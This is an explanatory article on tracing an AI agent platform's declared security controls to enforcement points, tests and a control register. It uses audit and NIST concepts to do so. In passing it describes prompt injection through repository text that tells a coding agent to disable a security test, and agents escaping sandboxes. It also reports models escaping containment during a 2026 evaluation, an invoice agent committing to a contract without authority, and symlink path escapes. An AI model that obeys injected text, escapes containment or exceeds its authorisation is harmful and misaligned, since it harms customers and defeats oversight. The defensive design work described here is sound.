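# Tracing declared security controls to verified enforcement in AI systems

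## Controls, enforcement points and evidence in an AI platform

A security control is a stated technical or organisational safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Organisations that run AI platforms state many such controls in contracts, security policies and answers to customers' questionnaires. Tracing a control means following the statement to whatever carries it out, and then to evidence that the control holds. The practice's idea of enforcement comes from research on operating systems in the early 1970s, and its methods for classifying evidence come from auditing.

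A hypothetical company rents AI agents to other businesses. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, and this company's agents read customers' documents, write and run code, and send email. The company declares 20 controls. One of them, E1, states that agents can open outbound network connections only to hosts on an approved list. The policy statement does not block traffic by itself, so a customer might ask what enforces E1, what evidence shows that it works, and who at the company would know if it had stopped working. Pointing to a firewall rule answers only the first question, because someone may have written the rule for a test environment or left a server out of it. The company records its answers in a control register, a table with one row per declared control.

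### The parts of the platform

Suppose a customer's employee asks an agent to go through the month's complaints about suppliers and write to the supplier with the most. The request goes to the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent by passing it inputs and carrying out its tool calls. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and sends both to the model. The model only produces output. If that output includes a tool call, the harness (or something the harness calls) does the work, so most controls are around the model rather than in it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, warns that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and the controls around it, since a harness does not isolate anything by itself.

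The agent finds the complaints by searching the retrieval store, an indexed collection of documents from which the platform fetches passages. It then writes a short script to count them. The script runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files, processes and the network. Traffic leaving the sandbox should pass through a network gateway, which allows or refuses each connection based on its destination. The agent sends the email through a connector, a tool that links the platform to an outside service. Many platforms offer such tools to agents through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol.

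An identity service establishes who requested the work and which agent is doing it. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the request creates a task token tied to the user and the running agent, and the platform exchanges that token for short-lived credentials limited to one resource and one action. The use of a log depends on where it comes from. Gateway logs record which action the agent attempted and with what authority, machine logs record the state of the workload at the time, and harness logs help explain why the agent acted.

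These parts seldom belong to one organisation. When a business runs its own agents, the model provider may supply only the model's output. When a provider runs the whole platform, it takes on more of the responsibility for isolating customers from each other, while the customer still decides who may use an agent and what data it may access. Mixed arrangements are common enough for OpenAI to state that customers remain responsible for connectors they manage, even when a remote agent calls them. This matters a good deal for E1 because a connector running on a third party's servers makes its own network connections, which bypass the company's gateway.

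Four more of the company's controls, set beside E1, show how the place of enforcement varies with the harm.

| Control | Statement | Component that could stop a breach |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Agents reach only listed hosts | Network gateway on the only route out of the sandbox |
| T1 | Each customer's retrieval index stays apart | Retrieval store, if it takes the customer's identity from the credential and not from the text of the query |
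| A1 | A person approves every external email | Mail connector, if it refuses to send without a matching approval |
| L1 | The platform logs every tool call | Tool gateway, if it writes the record before it forwards the call |
| K1 | The sandbox holds no long-lived credentials | Identity service that issues only short-lived ones, with a build step that rejects any sandbox image containing a key |

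L1 needs an enforcement point even though a log prevents nothing, because it requires every call to be logged. Unless some component refuses to run a call that it cannot record, the platform logs only the calls that reach the logger.

### Instructions and checks

The company could try to deliver E1 by listing the approved hosts in the agent's standing instructions and telling it to use no others. The agent would probably comply most of the time. But it might misread the instruction, treat it as less important than finishing the task, or follow conflicting instructions in a document it retrieved. The last of these failures is called prompt injection, and it works because retrieved text reaches the model through the same channel as legitimate instructions.

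In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own. Checks that do not depend on the agent's judgement contain the damage: repository rules that block the change, permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it, and limits on outbound traffic. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the proposal does not reach production.

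Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security vendor Pillar Security, makes the same distinction in a commentary for SC Media. He argues that a policy an agent is expected to follow differs from a control that prevents the agent from acting, and that authorisation therefore belongs outside the model. He was writing after OpenAI's models escaped containment during internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Karliner sells products in this area, and he concedes that the evaluation ran with reduced safeguards and did not resemble an ordinary business deployment. His team's seven case studies are perhaps more useful evidence. In them, coding agents escaped their sandboxes because trusted software outside acted on what the agents produced. A check on the sandbox's own network traffic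 would not necessarily detect this kind of escape.

A review model is a second model that reads a proposed action and flags concerns, which places it between a plain instruction and a hard check. OpenAI classes a review that only recommends escalation as advisory, and says such checks should never be the sole protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. If the harness blocks whatever the review model rejects, the two together count as an enforcement point because they can stop an action. They are a poor enforcement point for a rule like E1, because the same kind of text that misled the agent might also mislead the review model.

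Hard checks are also limited, because they enforce only what someone has managed to write down as a rule. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Every component allows the payment because the vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is under the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Preventing this requires a rule about the task or a person who must approve new commitments.

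### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a demanding account of enforcement since the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the main danger as a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs to take over the operating system. An agent that writes and runs its own code is in much the same position, whether hostile text has steered it or it has made a mistake.

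As a remedy, Anderson proposed the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list can be pictured as a matrix in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object the subject might try to access, and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. For E1, the rows are agents, the columns are hosts, and a cell either permits a connection or is empty. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement the concept a reference validation mechanism, and set three requirements for it.

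*Always invoked.* Every access must pass through the mechanism. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. So if the company lets its software-update service bypass the gateway, E1 also depends on the update service, and someone must inspect that service as closely as the gateway.

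*Tamper-proof.* A mechanism gives no protection against subjects that can alter it. For example, an agent that can edit the file of approved hosts, or that holds a credential for the system that stores the file, can give itself access to any host.

An enforcement mechanism must be small enough for analysis and testing to cover it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson had little faith in the alternative of hiring a team to break in, because such a team can reveal flaws, but if it fails, the system's security remains unknown. A gateway that compares a host name with a list is a plausible candidate for full analysis, and a much better one than a harness that also handles prompts, memory and retries.

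Anderson applied the requirements to a working machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call GCOS III, most of which ran in a privileged state where the hardware suspended the memory check, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself was counted as the mechanism, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for complete analysis. As for resistance to tampering, several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson added that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

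An enforcement point is the component that decides whether an action takes effect and can stop it. Under Anderson's requirements, a platform enforces a control when that component is outside the model, handles every action the control covers, cannot be tampered with by the agent and is simple enough to verify. Few real components fully meet this standard (a small gateway still runs on a large operating system), so in practice the standard is useful for showing where a given control falls short and by how much.

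Anderson's standard also assumes that the system has already identified its users reliably, that physical security is adequate and that the hardware works. A monitor enforces the list whatever it contains, so if a file-sharing site is among the approved hosts, an agent can upload a customer's records there without breaching E1. The mail connector behind A1 can verify that an approval exists and matches the message, but not that the person who clicked had read the text.

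### Design, operation and ways of gathering evidence

Auditors distinguish between whether a control would work if people ran it as described and whether it did work. This distinction applies in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the name the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) gives to a family of services in its *System and Organization Controls*.

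A SOC Type 1 report covers a company's description of its system and whether its controls are suitably designed (AccountingTools, *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports*). A Type 2 report gives an opinion on both the suitability of the design and the operating effectiveness of the controls (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* describes Type 1 as an assessment at a point in time and puts the period of a Type 2 report at 6 to 18 months. A Type 2 report also describes the accountant's tests and their results (Journal of Accountancy), so a customer can see the basis for the opinion.

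A1 can fail in its design or in its operation. If the agent can still edit the text after the approver sees the draft, the design is unsuitable, even if every approval for a year was on time. If the connector sends exactly the approved text, the design may be sound, but an engineer could have switched off the approval step in March to clear a backlog, which a design assessment in January would have missed.

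The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts evidence by how the assessor obtains it. NIST (2022) published the fifth revision of SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing controls, in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. NIST's glossary lists three assessment methods (examine, interview and test), which assessors apply to four kinds of assessment object (specifications, mechanisms, activities and individuals).

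NIST defines *examine* as checking, inspecting, reviewing, observing, studying or analysing something. For E1, an assessor might read the gateway's code and its list of hosts. NIST defines an interview as a discussion with individuals or groups that helps the assessor understand the control or locate evidence. The network engineer may mention that the list has a second copy for emergencies. A test, as NIST defines it, exercises the object under specified conditions and compares its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. The assessor could start a sandbox, try to reach a host that is not on the list, and see whether the connection fails.

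The methods establish different things, and teams go wrong when they substitute one for another. Reading a setting is examination, and it yields configuration evidence, which shows the setting's value but not what the system did. One successful test shows how the system behaved on one occasion. A claim about operation over six months needs tests spread across the period, or records from it that an assessor can examine. NIST's entry for *security control assessment* covers whether the controls are implemented correctly, whether they operate as intended and whether they produce the desired outcome. Teams can combine the different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

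### What makes AI platforms harder

These ideas come from outside AI, but most of them carry over to it. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) expect the assessment process to remain largely the same for systems that contain AI. However, AI systems often behave non-deterministically, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and they worry that assessors whose criteria come from conventional software may miss threats specific to AI. They propose that assessors look for each risk in four places: the operating environment, the software platform, the model, and the data used to train and tune it.

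Variation between runs especially weakens tests of instructions. If an agent ignores an instruction in 2 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, ten test runs have about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of showing no failure. A team that stopped there would report a working control. A gateway that applies a fixed rule does not vary in this way, so one refused connection is much stronger evidence about the next attempt by the same route. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about other routes.

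Other routes are a concern because an agent chooses how to reach its goal. Conventional software follows paths set by its developers, which a tester can list. OpenAI contrasts this with agents, which choose among the available tools and may take actions their developers did not anticipate. An agent that cannot fetch a page through the browser tool may try a shell command or a connector that accepts web addresses. OpenAI therefore recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as singly. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages are each a risk, but together they give an agent a way to disclose the data.

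In conventional software, a control usually changes through a code release, which leaves a record of review and tests. Controls on an AI platform can also change without any edit to the company's own code. An operator can rewrite the standing instructions in a text box, and a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. A connector that could only read may gain the ability to write after its supplier updates it, and OpenAI advises keeping any such new action blocked until the responsible owner has reviewed it. Without that block, a control such as A1 can lose its coverage. For example, the mail connector might still require approval for every message while an updated calendar connector can send invitations containing text to anyone without approval.

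## Listing every control and linking it to code, a test or an open issue

When a supplier updates a connector, someone at the company has to know that A1 depends on it. A control register can record this dependency if it lists every control and links each one to its code and evidence. Building one takes five steps. The team collects the company's declared controls, splits compound statements, and rewrites each statement as a checkable claim. It then links each claim to code, a test and an owner, and works backwards from the code to find controls missing from the list.

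### Collecting the declared controls

Different departments declare controls in different documents, including the security policy, customer contracts, answers to procurement questionnaires, product documentation and system cards (in which AI developers describe a model's tests and safeguards). The team copies each statement word for word and notes its source, version and audience. The exact words matter because the documents may disagree. For example, a policy might require approval only for external emails with attachments, while a salesperson has told a customer in writing that a person approves every external email. If the team records only the policy, it misses the promise the customer relies on.

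Published statements of controls are often too general to trace. Slavic401k, a US retirement-plan provider, lists its controls on a page titled *Information Assurance*, where many entries begin with "Mechanisms exist to". A customer learns from these entries that a mechanism exists, but not what it is, where it runs or whether anyone has tested it.

Software that the company buys or downloads comes with its own claims about security. For example, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks an agent's tool calls against policies before they run. Microsoft (2026) told developers that governance was "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away", meaning one installation command and some settings. The toolkit's index of security documents, Microsoft's *Security*, links to guarantees about isolation between customers who share an installation and to a checklist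 for operators. If the company repeats those guarantees in its contracts, they become its own declared controls, and it needs to know whether anyone has completed the checklist.

The team should read the limitations as closely as the guarantees. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit's audit trail records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. The toolkit does not revoke credentials when an agent moves between tasks, so an email token can outlast the task that needed it, which bears on K1. If a developer forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows every action, and in Microsoft's example the dashboard still shows "governed". Outsiders found three of the gaps on the page, including the one about missing policy files. Microsoft lists workarounds and planned work for most gaps, but it names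 no owners and gives only one target release. A business that relies on the toolkit therefore has to open and date its own issues.

Another source is the control catalogue, a published list of controls that an organisation can adopt. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, maintains one called the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), released on 22 June, cover 18 domains and are written for businesses that build end-user applications on models. A company that claims to follow the whole matrix has declared every applicable control in it, even if its website mentions only the matrix's name. The example company has adopted only a few of the controls, which keeps its register at 20 rows.

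NIST is preparing AI-specific overlays based on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, with guidance, that result from tailoring a baseline. NIST has not yet issued an overlay for AI agents, and that is the accurate answer if a customer's questionnaire asks whether the company complies with one. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline on predictive AI from January 2026. NIST plans to cover five use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. On 20 October 2026 it changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place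 of "Artificial Intelligence".

Other official lists are more recent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies add that the practices may also suit organisations that deploy them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include strict network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway, which is close to E1. OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, has given its examiners a framework with components on human oversight, testing and auditability. The example company is not a bank, but a bank that rents its agents may pass the examiners' questions on to it. The team adds a row to the register only when the company adopts a practice from either document or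 promises it to a customer.

### Splitting compound statements

One sentence can declare several controls. In the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, the audit policy control (A&A-01) requires a provider to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" its policies, procedures and standards, and a second sentence requires a review at least once a year. If a provider has written and approved a policy that nobody applies, no single entry for the state of the evidence would be accurate.

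A workable rule is to split a statement wherever one part can hold while another fails. Applied sensibly, the rule could give the company three rows for the seven verbs and three kinds of document, rather than 21: an approved policy exists, audits follow it, and someone reviewed it in the past year. The matrix's remediation control, A&A-06, splits in the same way, because a provider could keep a sound plan for correcting audit findings but fail to report progress to the people who need to know.

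Technical statements need the same treatment. Suppose the company states on its website that agents "run in isolated sandboxes with restricted network access and no standing credentials". This sentence combines E1 and K1, which are enforced at different points, with a promise of isolation, which depends on different software from either. The team gives each part its own row and keeps the original sentence on every row, because a customer will ask about the whole sentence, which is true only if every part is true.

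Splitting a control into several rows adds work because each row needs its own owner and evidence. It also increases the total number of controls, which changes the percentages the company later reports.

### Rewriting each statement as an auditable claim

Even a short, single statement may be impossible to check. "A person approves every external email" leaves open which emails count as external, whether one approval can cover several messages, and over what period the word "every" applies. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four elements:

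- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, obtainable from named writers
- the decision rule

These elements are adapted from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner asks before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails this check before anyone opens a log. The elements have to be set before anyone reaches a verdict, because a team that writes its decision rule after reading the logs can, without quite meaning to, choose a period or a definition of "external" that leaves out the awkward cases.

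E1 could be rewritten based on version 4 of the company's network policy, which permits only the hosts listed at the time of each connection. The claim would cover every outbound connection that a production sandbox opened in September 2026. The required records are the gateway's log, the cloud provider's record of network traffic, and the change history of the host list in the code repository. Stating who writes each record matters because the agent team cannot alter the cloud provider's record. Under the decision rule, the claim holds if the two traffic records match and every destination was on the list at the time. One connection to an unlisted host contradicts the claim, and a missing log may leave it undecided.

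The rewritten claim is narrower than the original statement because it leaves out connectors that run on suppliers' servers, which customers would probably assume "agents reach only listed hosts" covers. Zhao and colleagues narrow a statement similarly in their own example, from every external email to one month's emails with attachments. The team should record what it dropped, or somebody will later cite evidence for the narrow claim as proof of the broad one. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) has a useful table for this, with a "Not claimed" column beside each claim and its evidence. For example, Madatha's tests with deliberate violations support the claim that the mechanisms work as specified, and Madatha uses the extra column to make clear that they do not support a claim of better outcomes.

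Some controls don't concern actions. K1 covers what a sandbox contains, so its scope has to name sandbox images and running sandboxes instead of a set of events. Zhao and colleagues examined six claims that operators commonly make about agents' behaviour and records. The table is a condensed version of theirs.

| Claim as operators state it | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
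| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers of the model, tool definitions and system controls in the run records match those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | Each action, with details such as the recipient, matches an independent record, checked in both directions | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
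| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved permission from the authorisation server covers each action and its details, and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
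| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint held by another party, and completeness checked against a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive privilege | A named object and tool version, a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

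A1 is an instance of the approval claim, and L1 is slightly broader than the logging claim because it also covers internal tool calls. The company can copy the evidence for both from the table. It should also copy the last column so that customers can see those limits.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the trivial baseline in the last row with their own benchmark, CatchBench, which scores methods for spotting agent configurations that grant more privilege than the task requires. A combination of five rules scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that both misses and false alarms lower. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and on two of the six data sources it did slightly better than the five rules. A vendor who quoted only the rules' overall score would conceal both comparisons.

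The method has no track record. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether it leads auditors to better verdicts, and they constructed the records in their worked example for teaching. Still, its elements address an omission in official guidance. NIST's draft templates for AI documentation cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work, so they have no defined field for an approval gate like the one behind A1.

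### Linking each claim to code, a test and an owner

The team next looks for the enforcement point, which can be hard to find on agent platforms. Microsoft described agent security as scattered across system prompts, framework callbacks, application code, content classifiers and policy engines when it introduced a specification for agent controls. A1 might appear in the agent's instructions, a confirmation window and the mail connector. Only the connector can block sending, so the team records it in the register as the enforcement point and lists the other two as supporting measures.

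The link to code should give the repository, file, function and the version that the team examined, so that a stranger can follow it. E1 needs several links because it depends on the gateway's comparison of destinations, the host list and the routing rule that blocks other routes out of the sandbox. The tool gateway, in turn, may serve half a dozen controls, and an engineer who plans to change it needs to see all of them.

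Zheng and Yang (2026) give a compact example of such links in *CONTINUITY*. Their prototype requires a chain of signed records from the user's original authorisation to the agent's final action, so that components in between cannot alter the request unnoticed. They prove that the design is safe if seven conditions hold, and list the checks that implement each one. For example, the condition that every path to a protected effect passes a checkpoint maps to a broker that requires a permit. A test that uses an alternative path shows the harm that follows when this check is off.

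An appendix links broader claims to files and tests, but less precisely. The row for enforcing roots and roles points to one 1,523-line source file and a group of tests, so a reader still has to search for the relevant function. Zheng and Yang acknowledge a larger gap, which is that their proof concerns an abstract model and they have not proved that the Python code matches it. The 30 regression tests provide weaker evidence than a proof would, and only about the checks they exercise.

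Their experiments also show that a test can pass because of a component other than the one listed in the register. The researchers disabled checks one at a time and counted how many of 128 combinations of fault and application area then got through. Disabling the checks on where each field came from let 24 through, but disabling the check that a component never increases its own authority let none through, because other checks rejected the same faults. For important controls, the team can disable the listed component in a test environment and confirm that the test then fails.

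The entry for a test should list what the test attempts, the expected result, and when and on which version it last ran. For T1, the company plants a document with a unique phrase in one customer's index and searches for the phrase with another customer's credential. This search should find nothing. A second search with the owner's credential should find the document, which rules out a broken index as the reason the first search found nothing.

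Organisational controls may have no code. For example, a quarterly review of staff access links to the written procedure and the review records. Those records can serve as evidence that the control operates if they show who reviewed which accounts and what changed as a result, whereas a calendar invitation shows only that someone planned a meeting.

Every row also needs an owner who can get the component changed and will find out if it breaks. A named person is better than a team, because a team's name often stays in the spreadsheet long after a reorganisation has dissolved the team.

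Automatically maintained links still need to be checked by hand. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, keeps a trace from each requirement to the files that implement it and the tests that check it while coding agents work. It blocks some forbidden steps before they happen, but the trace depends on the agent calling an update command, and the system audits the result only afterwards. Engineers who fill in a register by hand also forget to update it, so in both cases someone has to sample the links and open the files they lead to.

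### Tracing backwards from the code

A team that starts from declared controls will miss any safeguard that nobody declared. So the team also lists the firewall rules, policy files, approval gates, security tests and alerts in the platform, and looks for the row to which each belongs. For example, it might find a rule in the tool gateway that stops an agent from deleting more than 50 files an hour, perhaps added by an engineer who told nobody after an accident. If the rule still matters, the team adds a row for it, because otherwise the next engineer may delete it as clutter. If the rule is no longer needed, the team removes it. Sometimes a rule that seems to have no row belongs to a declared control whose link has broken.

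The FSI Agent Governance Framework has 78 controls for AI agents and an engine that assesses some of them automatically. Its *Assessment Engine Coverage Matrix* (2026) documents a case of broken links. A script generates the matrix from the list of controls and the engine's code, and the matrix carries an instruction not to edit it by hand. The engine contains 11 evaluators, functions that each decide whether one condition holds. A drift warning in the matrix lists two evaluators that no check uses, one on access policies for Microsoft's Copilot Studio and one on security groups for production environments. The likely cause, according to the matrix, is that someone changed the wording of a condition in one file and it no longer matched the evaluator's name in another.

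There are far more gaps in the forward direction. Of the framework's 94 declared checks, the engine can score nine, people must answer 20 by hand, and 65 name a condition that has no evaluator. The engine returns "unknown" for those 65, which is the right default because returning "pass" would treat missing code as evidence of security.

The matrix marks seven of the 78 controls as automatic, 38 as manual and 33 as unimplemented. The label "automatic" is generous, because the engine can score every check in only one of those seven. The control on conditional access and phishing-resistant authentication, for example, is marked automatic because the engine can score one of its three checks, but it cannot score the check for phishing-resistant authentication. The summary does not show this, but the framework's maintainers publish the detail that reveals it, which few organisations do.

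The backward search should include agents' configuration files, although they may contain few explicit limits. Madatha examined 6,145 such files from public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1 per cent declared permission boundaries, compared with 33 per cent of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. Madatha cautions that the first figure is unreliable because the parser was fragile and found only 31 true cases. A more reliable result is that, after adjusting for copied projects, 10.1 per cent of the tracked files were exact duplicates across independent repositories. A developer who copies a configuration can bring in rules that nobody at the company has read.

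### The register's fields

Zhao and colleagues provide a worksheet with fields for the claim as stated, the policy and version, the actions and period, the records and their writers, the decision rule, the result, the gaps with next steps, and what cannot be verified. A control register can use all of these fields and add links to code and tests, an owner, and a decision about any gap. The company's row for A1 might look like this.

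| Field | Entry for A1 |
|---|---|
| Statement and source | "A person approves every external email", from the standard customer contract |
| Policy and version | Approval policy, version 3: a person must approve the recipient and text before sending |
| Actions and period | Every external email sent through the mail connector, September 2026 |
| Records and writers | Approval log (identity service); delivery log (mail server) |
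| Decision rule | Every delivery matches an earlier approval; one clear exception contradicts the claim |
| Not covered | Calendar invitations; whether the approver read the text |
| Enforcement point | Mail connector |
| Code location | The connector's function for matching messages to approvals, at a stated version |
| Test and last result | Change the recipient after approval, then send. Expected: refusal. Result on 2 October 2026: the connector sent the email |
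| Owner | The engineer in charge of the connector, by name |
| State of evidence | Failed |
| Decision | Open issue: match recipient and text before sending, due 15 November 2026 |

The last two fields, state of evidence and decision, must stay separate. The state of evidence describes the control and takes one of five values: verified, unverified, failed, not implemented or not applicable. The decision describes what the company is doing about it: none needed, open issue, or accepted until a date. Many registers merge the two into one status column, so when a manager accepts a failed control, the entry changes from "failed" to "accepted" and later readers can't see that the control failed. With separate columns, the state stays "failed" until a new test passes, whatever anyone decides.

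Separate columns also let a team record that it doesn't know whether a control works. An engineer who must mark an untested control as either "working" or "broken" will usually choose "working". With "unverified" as an option, the engineer can answer truthfully, and the team can then use the decision column to record either an issue to test the control or a person who accepts the uncertainty until a stated date. A control marked "not applicable" needs a short reason, preferably approved by someone other than its owner, because the label removes the control from every later count.

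The register is complete for now when every applicable row ends in a passing test or adequate operating record, an open issue, or a dated acceptance. Each open issue needs an owner and a due date, and should stay open until a repeat test passes, even if an engineer has already merged the fix. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines similarly call for a responsible person for each finding, a follow-up assessment, and records that link findings to remedial actions and verification results.

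### How the register compares with official forms

US government security practice spreads this information over several documents. The system security plan describes a system and how its operator implements each required control. NIST publishes a machine-readable format for these plans as part of OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, and says the format can hold the information in plans defined by its guide SP 800-18. *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) says the plan records each control's responsible parties, implementation status, origin, parameter values and description, along with what the system inherits from a provider or leaves to its customers. Evidence such as interview notes, screenshots and tool output goes into a separate document of assessment results.

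The company's register would be more useful with the inheritance field. For instance, T1 may depend partly on isolation that a database supplier provides, and the company would then need the supplier's evidence as well as its own.

The status field is less helpful for tracing. lmodel's *ImplementationStatusStateEnum*, a third-party rendering of the OSCAL schema, gives five recommended values: implemented, partial, planned, alternative and not-applicable. All five describe how far the operator has got with building the control, and lmodel's *ImplementationStatus* likewise defines status as the degree to which a control is implemented. Continuum GRC's *Understanding Implementation Status*, a compliance vendor's guide to the plan templates, explains "implemented" as fully implemented and operational. Before testing, the company could in good faith have entered "implemented" for T1, E1 and A1,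 although tests would later confirm T1 and refute A1.

OSCAL permits other values. According to NIST's reference for the format, an organisation can also attach its own properties for any purpose it finds useful. The company could therefore store its state of evidence and its decision beside the official status, and export its register as a standard plan.

Repairs go into a plan of action and milestones. Slavic401k describes its own plan in the usual terms, as a way to document planned fixes for weaknesses found in an assessment of the controls and to reduce or eliminate known vulnerabilities. A1 belongs there because a test found a weakness. E1 might not appear as a problem in either document, because the security plan lists it as implemented and the plan of action omits it, since nobody has assessed it. A register closes this gap if it requires a decision on every control marked "unverified".

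### What the coverage figures hide

After all five steps, the company's 20 controls stand as follows.

| State of evidence | Number | Named controls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 9 | T1 | None needed |
| Unverified | 5 | E1, L1 | Open issues to test them |
| Failed | 3 | A1 | Open issues to repair them |
| Not implemented | 2 | K1 | Accepted until stated dates |
| Not applicable | 1 | None | None needed, with a reason |

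One control, from a customer's questionnaire, concerns protecting training data. It does not apply because the company trains no models. Every other row meets the closing rule, so the register is in order, although the platform has known faults.

The percentage of rows filled in measures only paperwork, though it is the most flattering single number the company could put on a slide. It is 100 per cent because all 20 rows are full, including K1's, which records that nobody has built K1 and that a manager has accepted the risk for now.

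Another candidate is 89 per cent, since 17 of the 19 applicable controls have an implementation. This figure at least reflects the state of the platform, but it counts T1, which passed its test, the same as A1, whose connector sent an email to an unapproved recipient. It also counts E1, which has a gateway rule, although no one has yet tried to reach an unlisted host from a sandbox.

Only 9 of the 19 applicable controls (47 per cent) are verified. This is the figure to give a customer who accepts only one, but it needs explaining because it groups the five unverified controls with the five that have failed or do not exist. The number of working controls could be anywhere from nine, if none of the unverified ones works, to 14 (74 per cent), if they all do. Of the 12 controls with a test result or an adequate operating record, three failed, and at that rate one or two of the five unverified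 controls would fail too. That estimate may be optimistic, because teams tend to start with the controls that are easiest to test.

Bookkeeping changes can also raise the percentage without making the platform more secure. If the company relabelled its two unbuilt controls as not applicable, it could report 9 of 17, or 53 per cent. If it split T1 into three rows that all passed, it could report 11 of 21, or 52 per cent. Any comparison between two quarters or two vendors therefore requires the list of controls as well as the percentages.

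Finally, the count gives every control the same weight. E1, which limits where a customer's data can go if an agent is misled, counts the same as a rule about how long an idle session stays open. Even a verified row covers only the claim the team wrote, on the version it tested. T1's test covers searches in the retrieval store, so it would not detect a leak through passages the harness had cached elsewhere.

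## Why a configuration setting shows intent and not enforcement

The company's register marks E1 as unverified, although an engineer has written a gateway rule that permits only the approved hosts. The rule is good evidence of what the engineer intended, but six conditions must hold for a connection to an unlisted host to fail, and reading the rule confirms only the first.

1. The rule matches the policy.
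2. It has reached the environment where customers' agents run.
3. The gateway software interprets it as the engineer meant.
4. A running component has loaded it.
5. That component checks every route by which a connection can leave.
6. The component can stop a connection that it rejects.

E1 fails if any one of these six conditions fails. Suppose each has a 95 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. If an assessor reads the rule and confirms that it is correct, only five conditions remain in doubt, and the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and real failures tend to cluster because a team in a hurry makes several mistakes at once. Still, the calculation shows why a careful review of one file adds little confidence that E1 holds.

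### From the written rule to a running component

Some rules are broader than the policy from the start. An engineer who needs one software package might permit a cloud provider's whole domain, under which anyone can rent a server. A reviewer can find such rules by reading the host list for entries that no policy or request explains.

Deployment failures are harder to see because a reviewer who opens the code repository sees the correct file. The rule may exist only in the test environment, or a new region may start from last year's template. A reviewer can find the problem by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the hash of the copy on each production gateway, or by looking for gateways in the inventory that lack the rule.

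Software can also apply a rule differently from how its writer intended. If the gateway compares only the ends of host names, an entry for supplier.com also admits notsupplier.com. A similar mistake is possible in Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Its NetworkPolicy is a rule about traffic to and from pods, the units in which it runs programs. *Network Policies*, a page of the official Kubernetes documentation, explains that a selector in the rule determines which pods it covers. If a label in the selector is misspelt, the cluster accepts the rule without an error, but the rule covers the wrong pods or none. The mistake shows only when someone lists the pods that match.

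Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar problem with file permissions. A folder that a user has opened to an agent may contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the software checks the path before following the link, the path passes the check and the agent ends up outside the folder.

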